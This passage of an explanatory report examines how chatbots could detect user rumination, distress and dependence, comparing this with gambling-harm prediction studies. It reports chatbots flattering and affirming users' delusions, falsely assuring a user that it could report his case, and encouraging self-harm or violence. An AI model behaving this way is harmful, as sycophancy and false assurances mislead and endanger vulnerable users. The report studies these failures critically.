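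Sehgal and colleagues also tried to predict from the text alone which people had at least moderate symptoms. Their best model, which used the kinds of words people wrote, scored 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It found 48.7% of the people with these symptoms, and 34.1% of those it flagged had them, compared with 25% if people were chosen at random. They concluded that the model was too weak to justify silently screening private histories.

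Work on detecting rumination from language is at an earlier stage. In *Repetitive negative thinking moderates the association between self-referential thoughts and cognition*, Solé-Padullés, Perera-Cruz and colleagues (2026) asked 110 healthy older adults to think aloud, and used software to measure how much they talked about themselves, their emotional tone and whether they referred to the past or future. Participants also completed a questionnaire on repetitive negative thinking. The researchers were studying memory and other mental abilities, not trying to build a rumination detector.

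Moore and colleagues' research on delusional conversations gives a rough idea of how well a language model can judge individual messages. Their model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time across 28 categories, such as claims of sentience and expressions of loneliness. The categories did not include repetition by the user, which may be harder to judge because whether a message adds anything new depends on everything that came before it.

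A model may also fail to recognize reassurance-seeking when it sees only one question. *Position* (2025) gave three models 21 questions typical of people with health anxiety, including one from a user with chest pain that doctors had evaluated more than 20 times and found benign. The models connected only 33% to 43% of the questions with anxiety. The test was small and the models are now old, but it suggests that a record of earlier questions could be useful. A question about a mole is sensible on its own but more likely to be a compulsion if it is the user's ninth in a month.

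### Harmless repetition

People debugging a program may produce the highest repetition scores. They paste in the same code with one line changed, get the same error and ask again. Wang and colleagues treat a repeated request as a sign that the conversation isn't making progress, and the chatbot is often at fault. Someone with a broken spreadsheet needs a correct formula, and a question about their wellbeing would probably annoy them.

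Someone who asks for a twelfth version of a cover letter also sends almost the same request each time. In Wang and colleagues' health conversations, the odds of repetition were 1.68 times as high when users were creating something, and 1.40 times as high when the subject was psychology, identity or self-perception. Repetition alone therefore can't separate writing from worrying. The odds were also about four times as high on Gemini as on ChatGPT. Users chose their own chatbot, so this doesn't prove that Gemini was worse, but a threshold tuned on one service could flag far too many people on another.

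For some users, repetition is the purpose of the conversation. A language learner may say the same sentence ten times until the grammar is right. A best man rehearsing a speech may go through the same jokes all evening, and a patient may report her blood pressure every morning because her doctor asked her to keep a record.

Grief is a more difficult case. A widower may describe his wife's last day in hospital many times, with few new details, and sound desperately sad each time. This can be an ordinary part of mourning, and he may have come to the chatbot because he feels his friends are tired of listening. Pointing out that he keeps returning to the subject could hurt him badly.

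Repeated talk about a painful subject can also help. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, particularly when the subject was negative. That result covers mood at the time, not over the following months. Participants with mental disorders in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) described using chatbots to break anxious spirals into manageable steps. A trigger that fired as soon as an anxious thought recurred might interrupt such a user just as this was starting to help.

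### Adding a second signal

Rumination differs from problem-solving mainly in its lack of progress. *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression* describes it as going over negative experiences repeatedly without necessarily reaching a resolution. A repetition score measures only the repetition, not whether the user is getting closer to a resolution, so it needs a second signal to distinguish rumination from problem-solving.

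Using emotional tone as a second signal alongside repetition would exclude most cover letters and grammar drills, but not someone rehearsing a eulogy, who is both repetitive and sad. For reassurance-seeking, a better second signal is whether the chatbot has already answered the question. If it has given a user a reasonable answer three times and she asks again, a fourth answer is unlikely to settle the matter. For rumination, the software could check whether the conversation has produced any new fact or decision. For grief, it should probably wait until the user says they want to stop or that the conversations are making things worse.

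### Naming the loop without scolding

"You have asked this five times" is accurate, but it sounds like a complaint. The woman could instead see: "The question of whether the quarrel was your fault has come up a few times tonight, and the answers don't seem to be settling it. Would you like to go through what happened, leave it until tomorrow, or carry on?" This wording names the subject she raised and puts the fault on the answers rather than on her. It also does little harm if the software is wrong, because a man rehearsing a speech can choose to carry on.

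The study *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) used a similar tone in its instructions to a chatbot that guided people through a stressful thought. The chatbot was told to notice possible thinking patterns "gently", avoid diagnosis, and help users write a more balanced thought themselves without telling them what to believe. But those users had chosen to do the exercise, and someone who receives an unexpected check-in may be less receptive.

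The check-in shouldn't answer the question again, because even a kind reply such as "You did nothing wrong" continues the cycle for someone seeking reassurance. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots might stop answering questions that users ask repeatedly, and one person in her study reported that ChatGPT had done so. A flat refusal seems risky as a general rule, since the software can't diagnose OCD and the user can ask another chatbot within seconds. Zaboski and colleagues want patients to experience some delay and uncertainty, but they also warn that a source that never answers is not ideal. A reasonable compromise is to refer once to the earlier answer and then ask what would help the user leave the question alone for now.

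A better reply may work as well as a separate prompt. Goichman-Magril (2026), in *Is AI making your crisis worse?*, describes research in *Nature Medicine* on 810 simulated conversations. When the researchers replaced one chatbot reply at the point of escalation with a safer one, the later exchanges improved. Real users may not respond as the simulated ones did, but a company could test the same change without interrupting anyone.

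*Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's account of using ChatGPT for panic attacks over three years, proposes "Closure" as a design aim, meaning that the person stops repeatedly checking or asking for reassurance. The writer found that a reassuring answer could still leave the wish to check again. A company that tests a check-in should therefore count how often users repeat the same question over the following days, because a user who closes the app at midnight may ask it again the next morning.

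## Sentiment and signs of distress

Software can score how low a user sounds, but designers often confuse three different measurements. Tone is how positive or negative a message sounds. A change in tone is a trend over many messages. An explicit statement of risk is a message such as "I want to die", whatever its tone. A student who calls her essay a catastrophe may sound desperate but be safe, and someone who has decided on suicide may write calmly.

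### How software scores emotion

The simplest way to measure sentiment is with a word list. Each word has a fixed value, perhaps −3 for "hopeless" and +2 for "glad", and the software averages the values in a message. Anyone can inspect the list, and the software runs easily on a phone. But it scores "I'm not hopeless any more" as negative unless it has a rule for "not", and it misses the sadness in "I can't see the point of getting up".

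A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognize combinations of words. Its mistakes depend on those examples. Training on product reviews, for example, helps it recognize disappointed customers but is not much help in recognizing bereaved users.

A language model can also judge messages, given an ordinary-language description of what to look for and some of the preceding conversation. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate how well each message matched a description, from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. They counted a score of seven as a match for most descriptions, but required nine for those concerning harm to reduce false positives.

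The instructions in a classifier's prompt matter as much as the cutoff. One prompt in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) includes the line "When in doubt, classify as suicide" and lists overwhelming stress among the warning signs. In a chatbot, such a prompt would probably flag many people who were just having a bad week.

### Level, slope and volatility

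Software can summarize a series of scores by level, slope or volatility. The level is the average. The slope is the change per message, found by fitting a straight line through the scores. Volatility is the average size of the jump from one message to the next, in either direction. The scores below are invented and run from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive).

| Conversation | Scores | Level | Slope | Volatility |
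|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widower describing his wife's last day | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman going over a quarrel | 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Role-player alternating tragedy and jokes | −4, 1, −4, 1, −4 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Man who believes he has made a great discovery | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The widower, the woman and the role-player have the same average tone, so a rule based on that average can't distinguish them. A rule based on the change in tone would identify the woman, whose mood is getting worse as she talks. No rule triggered by low or falling tone would fire for the man, although he may be in the most trouble.

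One wrongly scored message can also reverse the trend in a short series. If the woman's last message were a bitter joke ("Sister of the year, me!") and the software scored it +2 instead of −4, her slope would go from −1 to +0.2. Morrin and colleagues describe mental health risk in chatbot use as developing over time, which supports measuring change, but preferably over days or weeks rather than five messages.

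### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has tried this kind of measurement in a study of ordinary ChatGPT use, for which Phang and colleagues made about 36 million automated classifications. They used 25 classifiers, each a question that a language model answered with yes, no or unsure.

Five broad classifiers checked conversations for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. A positive result triggered the relevant narrower classifiers. Twelve of these covered the user's messages (is the user seeking support?), six covered the chatbot's (does it call the user "honey"?), and two covered an exchange between them. This order saves a lot of computing because most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrow classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss.

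The checks on accuracy were modest. Phang and colleagues tried each classifier on a small set of internal examples, then compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which supports comparisons between groups. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of individual conversations. A trigger has to be precise about individuals because it interrupts one person at a time.

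They also warn that false positives are a problem in long conversations when one flagged message is enough to mark the whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages at random would mark 13% of harmless conversations with 14 messages and 63% of those with 100, so the rule would partly depend on conversation length.

Emotional use was very concentrated. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these heavy users triggered them in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

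For users with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers also fitted a trend line to each user's daily share of flagged conversations. The share was flat or falling for most users and rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was due to the chatbot or to something else in these users' lives, such as a breakup. A designer could use this trend to choose which users to check in with, but not to tell them what is wrong with them.

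The same threshold would not suit every product. In an earlier sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

### How accurately software detects distress

Several newer studies report sensitivity and specificity for crisis detection. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter made by the health company Verily, where most of them work, with general safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested a language-model judge on real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Clinicians supplied the correct answers in both studies.

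| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| NVIDIA filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 75.9% | 75.6% |
| Verily filter | 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI filter | 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset | 88.2% | 89.9% |
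| NVIDIA filter | 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| Judge for Ash | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% |

The simulated test was easy in one respect, because its harmless messages were about matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results, while 91% of its crisis messages stated the risk directly. A filter can do very well on it by telling a billing question from "I want to kill myself". A chatbot's harder task is to recognize someone who is miserable but in no danger, and the test included few such messages, if any. The test also covered abuse, eating disorders and other crises that not all of the general filters were designed to detect, which partly explains OpenAI's 41.9%.

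On the NVIDIA dataset, the Verily filter's specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. If 2% of messages came from people in crisis, the share of its alerts that were correct would fall from about 72% to 12%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should review the alerts.

The Ash result is more relevant because the conversations were real, but it is based on only six cases, so the margin of error for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Five of the judge's eleven alerts were false, even in an app where 1% of the sampled conversations involved suicide or self-harm.

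Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 Ash conversations for cases that the app's separate safety classifier had missed. The judge read each conversation four times. In the September 2025 half of the sample, a conversation the classifier had not flagged went to clinicians if at least one of the four readings was positive. The clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of these 276 conversations. This was more work than they could sustain, so the researchers required three positive readings for the December half.

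The classifier caught 456 of the conversations the judge flagged, and clinicians confirmed another 80 that it missed. If all 456 were genuine, it caught about 85% of the cases found. All the users had agreed to share their data for research, and they may have been more open than other users.

People at risk often speak indirectly, so a good test should vary how much they reveal. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) did this with 90 simulated conversations, whose invented users varied in suicide risk and in willingness to disclose it.

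Dependence is harder to define than suicidal intent, but software can detect some of the behaviours associated with it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, recent open models satisfactorily detected 12 of 14 such behaviours with at least one set-up tested. It is uncertain how well this would generalize for behaviours that only a few users had shown. The behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, scattered through otherwise ordinary talk, so a detector that samples only occasional messages could easily miss the pattern.

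Disagreement among people about the right answer also limits any detector's measured accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Moore and colleagues' human readers reached 0.613 with one another across 28 kinds of message. The model's agreement with the human majority was nearly as high, at 0.566, but neither figure is high enough to suggest that a single message is usually enough to judge by.

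### Language, slang, irony and fiction

A detector that works in English may fail in other languages. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tested how well models judged the severity of depression in simulated people. One small open model, DeepSeek-R1-8B, was right 98% of the time in English but only 67% in Hindi and 63% in Bengali. Larger models varied less, though all did best in English.

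*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B underestimated depression more often when prompted in Chinese than in English. A company that used one threshold for both languages would probably miss signs of depression more often in Chinese speakers. Translating an English test set is an easy way to check for such errors, but translated sentences may not resemble what people actually write. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) instead used data originally written in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai.

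Dialect and slang can also be misread within a single language. An Irish user who writes "I'm wrecked" is probably tired. Nelson and colleagues included misspellings, texting shorthand and masked terms such as "unalive", but their language categories did not include dialect. Some users may also write in a private code. One Ash user had assigned shapes and colours to self-harm and to levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot, which had the explanation in its context, offered crisis resources.

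Irony is easier to recognize in context. "This spreadsheet makes me want to die" looks alarming on its own, but much less so after forty messages about a broken formula. Even then, the message could still be a sign of real distress, since people also joke about things they mean.

Signs of distress are harder to interpret when the user is writing fiction. *Who's in Charge?* told its classifier not to count role-play, or affectionate names for the chatbot, as dependence unless there were signs of dysfunction. This avoids many needless alerts. But one participant in Moore and colleagues' study started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A designer can exempt fiction from the trigger, but should keep checking whether the user still treats it as fiction.

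### Does negative tone mean harm?

Many people who sound distressed were sad before they opened the app, and some may feel better for having talked, but a trigger based on tone treats their distress as a sign that the conversation is harming them. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell more among those who used a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The chatbot was designed for treatment, so the result may not apply to a general assistant, but it does show that people in distress can benefit from talking to a chatbot.

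Results were more mixed in the four-week ChatGPT trial. Conversations on the assigned personal topics, such as a treasured memory, triggered the emotion classifiers more often. After adjusting for time spent, Phang and colleagues report that people assigned personal topics were lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but less emotionally dependent and less prone to problematic use. With longer use, these differences were no longer statistically significant. In this comparison, a trigger that treated emotional content as a sign of dependence would have flagged the less dependent group more often.

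One conversation in the Ash audit shows the same difficulty. A user who wanted to cut themselves talked with the chatbot and afterwards wrote that "the urge went away". The auditors still counted the conversation as a failure because the chatbot had offered no crisis resources. That rule was reasonable for an audit, and one grateful message doesn't prove lasting benefit. But a break reminder triggered by the user's tone might have ended the conversation before it helped.

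The slope of the sentiment score helps somewhat. A user whose score rises from −4 to −1 over an hour still has a low average, but the conversation seems to be going well, and a check-in could wait.

The opposite error, missing a harmful conversation because its tone is positive, is more dangerous, because harmful conversations can be joyful. In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes Grok telling a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis that Thursdays leak "because they're watercolor gods". That sentence would register little negative sentiment.

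According to a lawsuit described in Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), Michael Lines came to believe that he was Jesus and that ChatGPT was God, and then attempted suicide to "come home". He had told the chatbot that he feared he was delusional. A court has yet to decide these allegations, but in the case they describe, that plain statement would have been a better trigger than his mood.

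### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025, conversations with ChatGPT took over the life of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how he spent 300 hours in these conversations and became convinced that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential.

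Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, got Brooks's permission to analyze the transcripts, which are longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. ChatGPT had told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency. After about three weeks, he came out of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

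When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode, it gave him false assurances. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't send a conversation for human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged him.

He wrote to OpenAI's support staff instead, describing a severe psychological impact. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing its stored memories. When he objected that he was reporting psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He then sent files of excerpts, but OpenAI still didn't engage with the details. A check-in that invites users to report a problem doesn't help them if their reports are handled this way.

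Adler ran the transcripts through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT, as part of the same research on emotional use, and released publicly. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness", according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Both classifiers scored the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's emotions. This is probably the most useful lesson of the case for designers, because Brooks was excited for much of the time and a search for sadness could have missed him.

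However, the percentages have no comparison group. ChatGPT was very agreeable at the time, and the same classifiers might have flagged many of its messages in ordinary conversations, such as those about planning a holiday. Before using the classifiers in a trigger rule, a company would have to run them on ordinary conversations and find a threshold that separates these from concerning ones.

Three hundred hours in less than a month is more than ten hours a day, so even a simple timer would have fired daily. Detection was not the hardest part. Adler told Nolan that the classifier signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to distress and begun encouraging breaks.

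*AI craziness mitigation efforts* summarizes Adler's proposals, which include moving users into new chats and making the chatbot slower to ask follow-up questions. A high agreement score could trigger either change without any claim about the user's mental health.

### Responding to explicit statements of risk

Someone who writes that they intend to kill themselves needs an immediate response to that message. A break reminder would be the wrong response, because it suggests leaving what may be the only conversation the person is having. The rule for explicit risk should therefore run separately from break reminders. It shouldn't wait for a time threshold or for the minimum interval between reminders to expire, and it should hold back any break reminder while the exchange continues. Some American laws require companies to have a crisis protocol whether or not they send reminders.

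In Ash, for example, a fast classifier flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks it. If the second model also flags the message, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and a route to human help. The conversation can continue below the banner, with closer safety monitoring for up to five turns. The chatbot itself can also offer resources, and it did so in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed.

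Relying on the chatbot alone would be risky. In Moore and colleagues' logs, mostly from GPT-4o, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and in 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, so threats to other people need the same separate rule.

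Chatbots need to respond to signs of distress quickly as well as detect them. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned to "spill blood" and provoke the police into shooting him. The first replies appeared to encourage him. The safety filters activated only later, with messages urging him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day.

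Showing a phone number may not be enough. Many people in Moore and colleagues' study went through repeated crises while using chatbots, and the researchers suggest exploring whether trained crisis responders could join the chat. They also note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help, which is a reason to keep the conversation open while adding human support.

### The objection to reading people's emotions

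People tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else, and many would dislike having software rate their sadness as they type. The ratings may be wrong, and a stored history of low moods could embarrass them or interest advertisers. Users who know about the ratings may also start choosing their words carefully, which would make the ratings less accurate and the chatbot less useful to them. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Agony of Opacity* that people in severe distress already understand little about how a chatbot processes what they say, and that this can deepen their distress.

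Scanning messages automatically means that no stranger has to read them, but it can still leave a sensitive record. The usual defence of scanning is that the chatbot has to process the words anyway to answer them, and that no person needs to see them. Phang and colleagues' classifiers ran automatically, and the study kept only the resulting categories. However, the categories remained linked to internal user identifiers so that the researchers could follow people over time, and a label such as "potentially dependent" is sensitive even without the conversation behind it.

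Pendse and colleagues propose treating consent as a continuing conversation. A chatbot would explain early on what kinds of message lead it to step in, and users could record, while calm, what they would want it to do if they were in distress. The chatbot would also adjust how strongly it responds and let users challenge its response. The woman with the companion app might choose a gentle question after an hour of falling mood, or no tone monitoring. Extra steps before getting help can drive people away, so the first explanation should probably take a sentence or two.

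A company can also limit what it measures by scoring the chatbot's own replies for flattery, which would have been informative in Brooks's case, and discarding any score of the user's tone when the session ends. There is a much stronger case for detecting explicit statements of suicidal intent by default, because the danger is immediate and the user has put it into words. China's rules leave companies less room to limit what they measure, because they require companies to act on signs of dependence, and a company can hardly look for those signs without examining how people use the chatbot or what they write.

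## Which signals predicted harm in online gambling

Researchers have tested trigger signals much more thoroughly in online gambling than in chatbots. A gambling site records every login, deposit, bet and result under an identified account, so researchers don't have to rely on players' memories of what they did. They can compare these records with players' answers to the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a widely used nine-question survey. It asks, for example, whether people have bet more than they could afford or gone back to try to win back lost money. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 indicates problem gambling.

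Many gambling sites also have to look for customers whose gambling may be harming them. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka) reports that at least 11 European countries have legal provisions or principles on this. The sites look for markers of harm, patterns in account data associated with gambling problems.

The harm is also common enough to study. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 1.4% of adults worldwide are problem gamblers, as are about 16% of people who play online casino games or slots.

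### How a prediction study works

*Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems* (Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues, 2022) used records from France's online gambling regulator, which held data from every licensed poker, horse-racing and sports-betting site and could combine the accounts of people who used several. The regulator emailed a survey to 840,797 account holders, and 9,306 completed it. The researchers then removed new accounts and people who hadn't gambled recently, which left 7,359 players.

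They then tried to predict which players had a questionnaire score of 8 or more for the past thirty days. About 7.4% of the players did. From each player's account records, they calculated 22 numbers, called features, including the number of bets, deposits and days with any gambling. Some features measured how far recent gambling departed from the player's habits over the previous three months.

The researchers used the features and questionnaire results of 80% of the players to train a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree sorts players with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone made more than five deposits. The researchers then tested the program on the other 1,472 players. It flagged 83 of the 110 problem gamblers (a sensitivity of 76%) and 300 of the 1,362 other players (a specificity of 78%). Only 22% of the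 players it flagged were problem gamblers.

Most of these studies summarize accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen player without a problem. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The French model had an AUC of 0.82.

Deposits were most useful for finding people with serious problems, while the number of bets and the amount wagered were more useful for finding people with milder problems. Perrot and colleagues suggest that betting mostly shows how involved someone is in gambling, whereas deposits show money leaving their bank account. Two measures of chasing losses (continuing to gamble to win back lost money) ranked low. The study couldn't rank session length because the organizations that supplied the data left it out as too demanding to compute.

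### Results from casinos and bookmakers

France bans online casinos, so the French results don't cover them. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) studied 945 players at a European online casino who chose to fill in the questionnaire on its website. About 26% were problem gamblers, and the best model had an AUC of 0.73. Its most important features included age, the amounts deposited and bet, losses per session and deposits per session.

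The problem gamblers made 1.41 deposits per session, compared with 1.04 for the others. They also ended 78% of their sessions with less than €5 in the account, compared with 65%. But they gambled on fewer days in the month (5.8 against 8.3) and bet less than half as much in total, probably because 46% of them had taken a "play break", a period in which they blocked themselves from gambling, compared with 12% of the others. A trigger based on total use alone would have missed many people who were struggling to control their gambling.

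Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, used records from a North American site that offered lotteries, casino games, bingo and sports betting. They had 1,611 players but left out the 648 who played only the lottery. Among the remaining 963, 168 were problem gamblers. These are the averages for the thirty days before the questionnaire:

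| Measure | Problem gamblers | Other players |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deposits | 34 | 14 |
| Deposits per day | 1.76 | 0.83 |
| Deposits per session | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Session length | 33 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Days with gambling | 16 | 15 |

The simplest model had the highest AUC, 0.79. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 52% of the problem gamblers, and 23% of the players it flagged were problem gamblers. The test covered only about 190 people, so these figures are imprecise.

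Auer and Griffiths also conclude that behaviour predicts problem gambling well enough without the amounts of money involved. That would be encouraging for chatbot designers, but the comparison behind it is doubtful. They report that adding the money variables made a statistical model fit worse, but adding variables to this kind of model can't worsen its fit to the same data. The behavioural variables also include the number of deposits, which still concerns money.

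*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked survey answers from 1,470 customers of two betting sites in Australia to their account records. Models that used only the account data predicted problem gambling with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.75. The most predictive features were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet. Models using six months of records did no better than those using thirty days.

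The researchers then added survey answers about how satisfied people were with their gambling and how many gambling accounts they held. According to a University of Sydney summary of the study, adding the number of accounts alone raised the AUC only from 0.752 to 0.758, while adding satisfaction alone raised it to 0.837 and adding both raised it to 0.850.

The largest of these studies had the weakest result, with an AUC of only about 0.61. *Insights into the temporal dynamics of identifying problem gambling* (Andersson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35,048 players at a Swedish operator. It used risk ratings by the operator's staff as the outcome, instead of questionnaire scores, and tested the model on a later year of data. Chasing losses was the strongest feature, followed by the trend in the player's balance. With the full data, the model caught 83% of higher-risk players but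 also wrongly flagged 79% of low-risk ones.

The staff had mostly reviewed players who already seemed to be in trouble, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. They had also based their ratings partly on deposits, session length and the use of tools such as limits. The ranking may therefore reflect how the staff made decisions as much as who was harmed.

Murch reports similar accuracy in two tests on customers of a Quebec gambling site, in 2019 and 2022. Both models correctly identified about 82% of problem gamblers and 72% to 74% of other players. The important features included frequent deposits and week-to-week variation in how much people bet.

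### How the signals compare

Some earlier studies predicted self-exclusion (players asking a site to block them) rather than questionnaire scores. *Online Problem Gambling* describes one by Braverman and Shaffer, who grouped 530 sports bettors by how much and how often they bet in their first month, how much their betting varied and whether it was rising. In the group they identified as high-risk, 70% later excluded themselves or closed their accounts. The table combines these results with those of the studies above.

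| Signal | How well it predicted problems |
|---|---|
| Deposit frequency | The most consistent signal, important in every questionnaire study above |
| Session length | Some value, especially for casino players, but two of the main studies did not measure it |
| Number of bets | Better for mild problems and for sports bettors than for severe problems |
| Chasing losses | Strongest feature in Sweden, weak in France, with different definitions |
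| Variability | Important in Quebec and in studies of self-exclusion |
| Night play | Often on monitoring lists, but missing from the main feature rankings |
| Change over time | Useful in Sweden and in the study of first-month betting |

Session length and number of bets were useful but less reliable than deposit frequency. In the 2026 study, session length ranked seventh of eight important features, although the total number of deposits ranked eighth. Even problem gamblers' sessions averaged only 33 minutes, so a one-hour timer would not have gone off in a typical session. However, Auer and Griffiths used a 15-minute gap limit to separate sessions, which keeps the measured sessions short.

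How useful a signal is also depends on the game. Auer and Griffiths describe a comparison of 5,000 casino players with 5,000 sports bettors, half of whom had excluded themselves because of gambling problems. Key predictors included session length for the casino players and the number of daily bets for the sports bettors.

Deposit frequency and chasing losses are hard to separate, because someone who deposits again mid-session has often lost their earlier deposit. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) therefore includes frequent deposits within a session among five possible measures of chasing. Perrot and colleagues instead counted three deposits within twelve hours, or a deposit within an hour of a bet, as chasing. The total number of deposits could have given the forest much of the same information, so their weak result for chasing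 is consistent with their strong result for deposits.

Auer and Griffiths cite a study of 2,157 self-excluded Canadian players and 17,526 others in which variation in the money bet per session was the strongest predictor of self-exclusion. Variable betting may indicate a loss of control that average spending doesn't show. A player who bets €50 every week has the same four-week average as one who bets nothing for three weeks and then €200 in one night.

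There is little evidence on late-night gambling as a separate signal. Neither the French study nor the 2026 study used time of day as a feature, so their results don't show whether it is useful.

### What regulators and companies monitor

According to Marionneau and colleagues, Britain's Gambling Commission recommends that operators monitor seven categories of indicator: spending patterns, amount spent, time, behaviour, contact from the customer, use of gambling management tools, and the account. France's regulator recommends monitoring transactions and time spent, along with signs of limit-setting, help-seeking and attitudes to gambling.

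The Dutch list is more concrete. It includes gambling for more than six hours in a 24-hour period, having too little money in the bank to cover a transfer, and using credit cards or e-wallets for deposits. The six-hour signal covers a whole day, so a player can't avoid it by taking short breaks.

Operators can be fined for failing to meet these duties. Ghaharian and colleagues describe a British bookmaker that was fined about £0.7 million in 2025, partly for not identifying a customer as possibly at risk after they had staked £23,674 in 13 days.

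Five large operators also developed a shared set of nine markers, which McAuliffe, Louderback and colleagues (2022) tested on sports bettors. The markers include increases in gambling, failed deposits and late-night play. Each marker is scored from 0 to 3. A total of 7 or less triggers no intervention, and higher totals trigger one of three levels of intervention.

Some markers use a fixed threshold, such as 20 or more deposits in 28 days. Others compare players with their own past, such as a deposit 2.5 times as large as their six-month average. The threshold of 20 deposits seems reasonable because it falls between the 2026 averages of 34 for problem gamblers and 14 for other players. Auer and Griffiths report that fewer than 1% of the bettors scored high enough for an intervention on an average day. Marionneau and colleagues suggest that the thresholds may be too high, since problem gambling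 is considerably more common than that among online players. But a daily count will be lower than a count of all problem gamblers, because not all of them play every day.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Self-exclusion is a poor measure of harm, though it is a convenient outcome because it appears in the records. According to Auer and Griffiths' summary, *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* found that 19% of players who chose a six-month exclusion had gambled for less than a day, and half had opened their account within the previous week. *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, an interview study from Sweden, found that people's reasons for self-excluding included proving to others that they were willing to quit.

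Self-exclusion also misses many people with problems. In the French test group, only 38% of the problem gamblers had ever temporarily excluded themselves, compared with 4% of people who reported no problems. Someone who has self-excluded is therefore much more likely to have a problem, but never having done so is only weak evidence that a person doesn't have one.

Questionnaires are better, though people can answer them carelessly or dishonestly. In the 2022 casino study, 60 of 1,287 players answered "almost always" to all nine questions. Removing people who had answered implausibly fast left 945 players in the analysis, only 11 of whom had answered that way. In France, only about 1% of the people invited completed the survey, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

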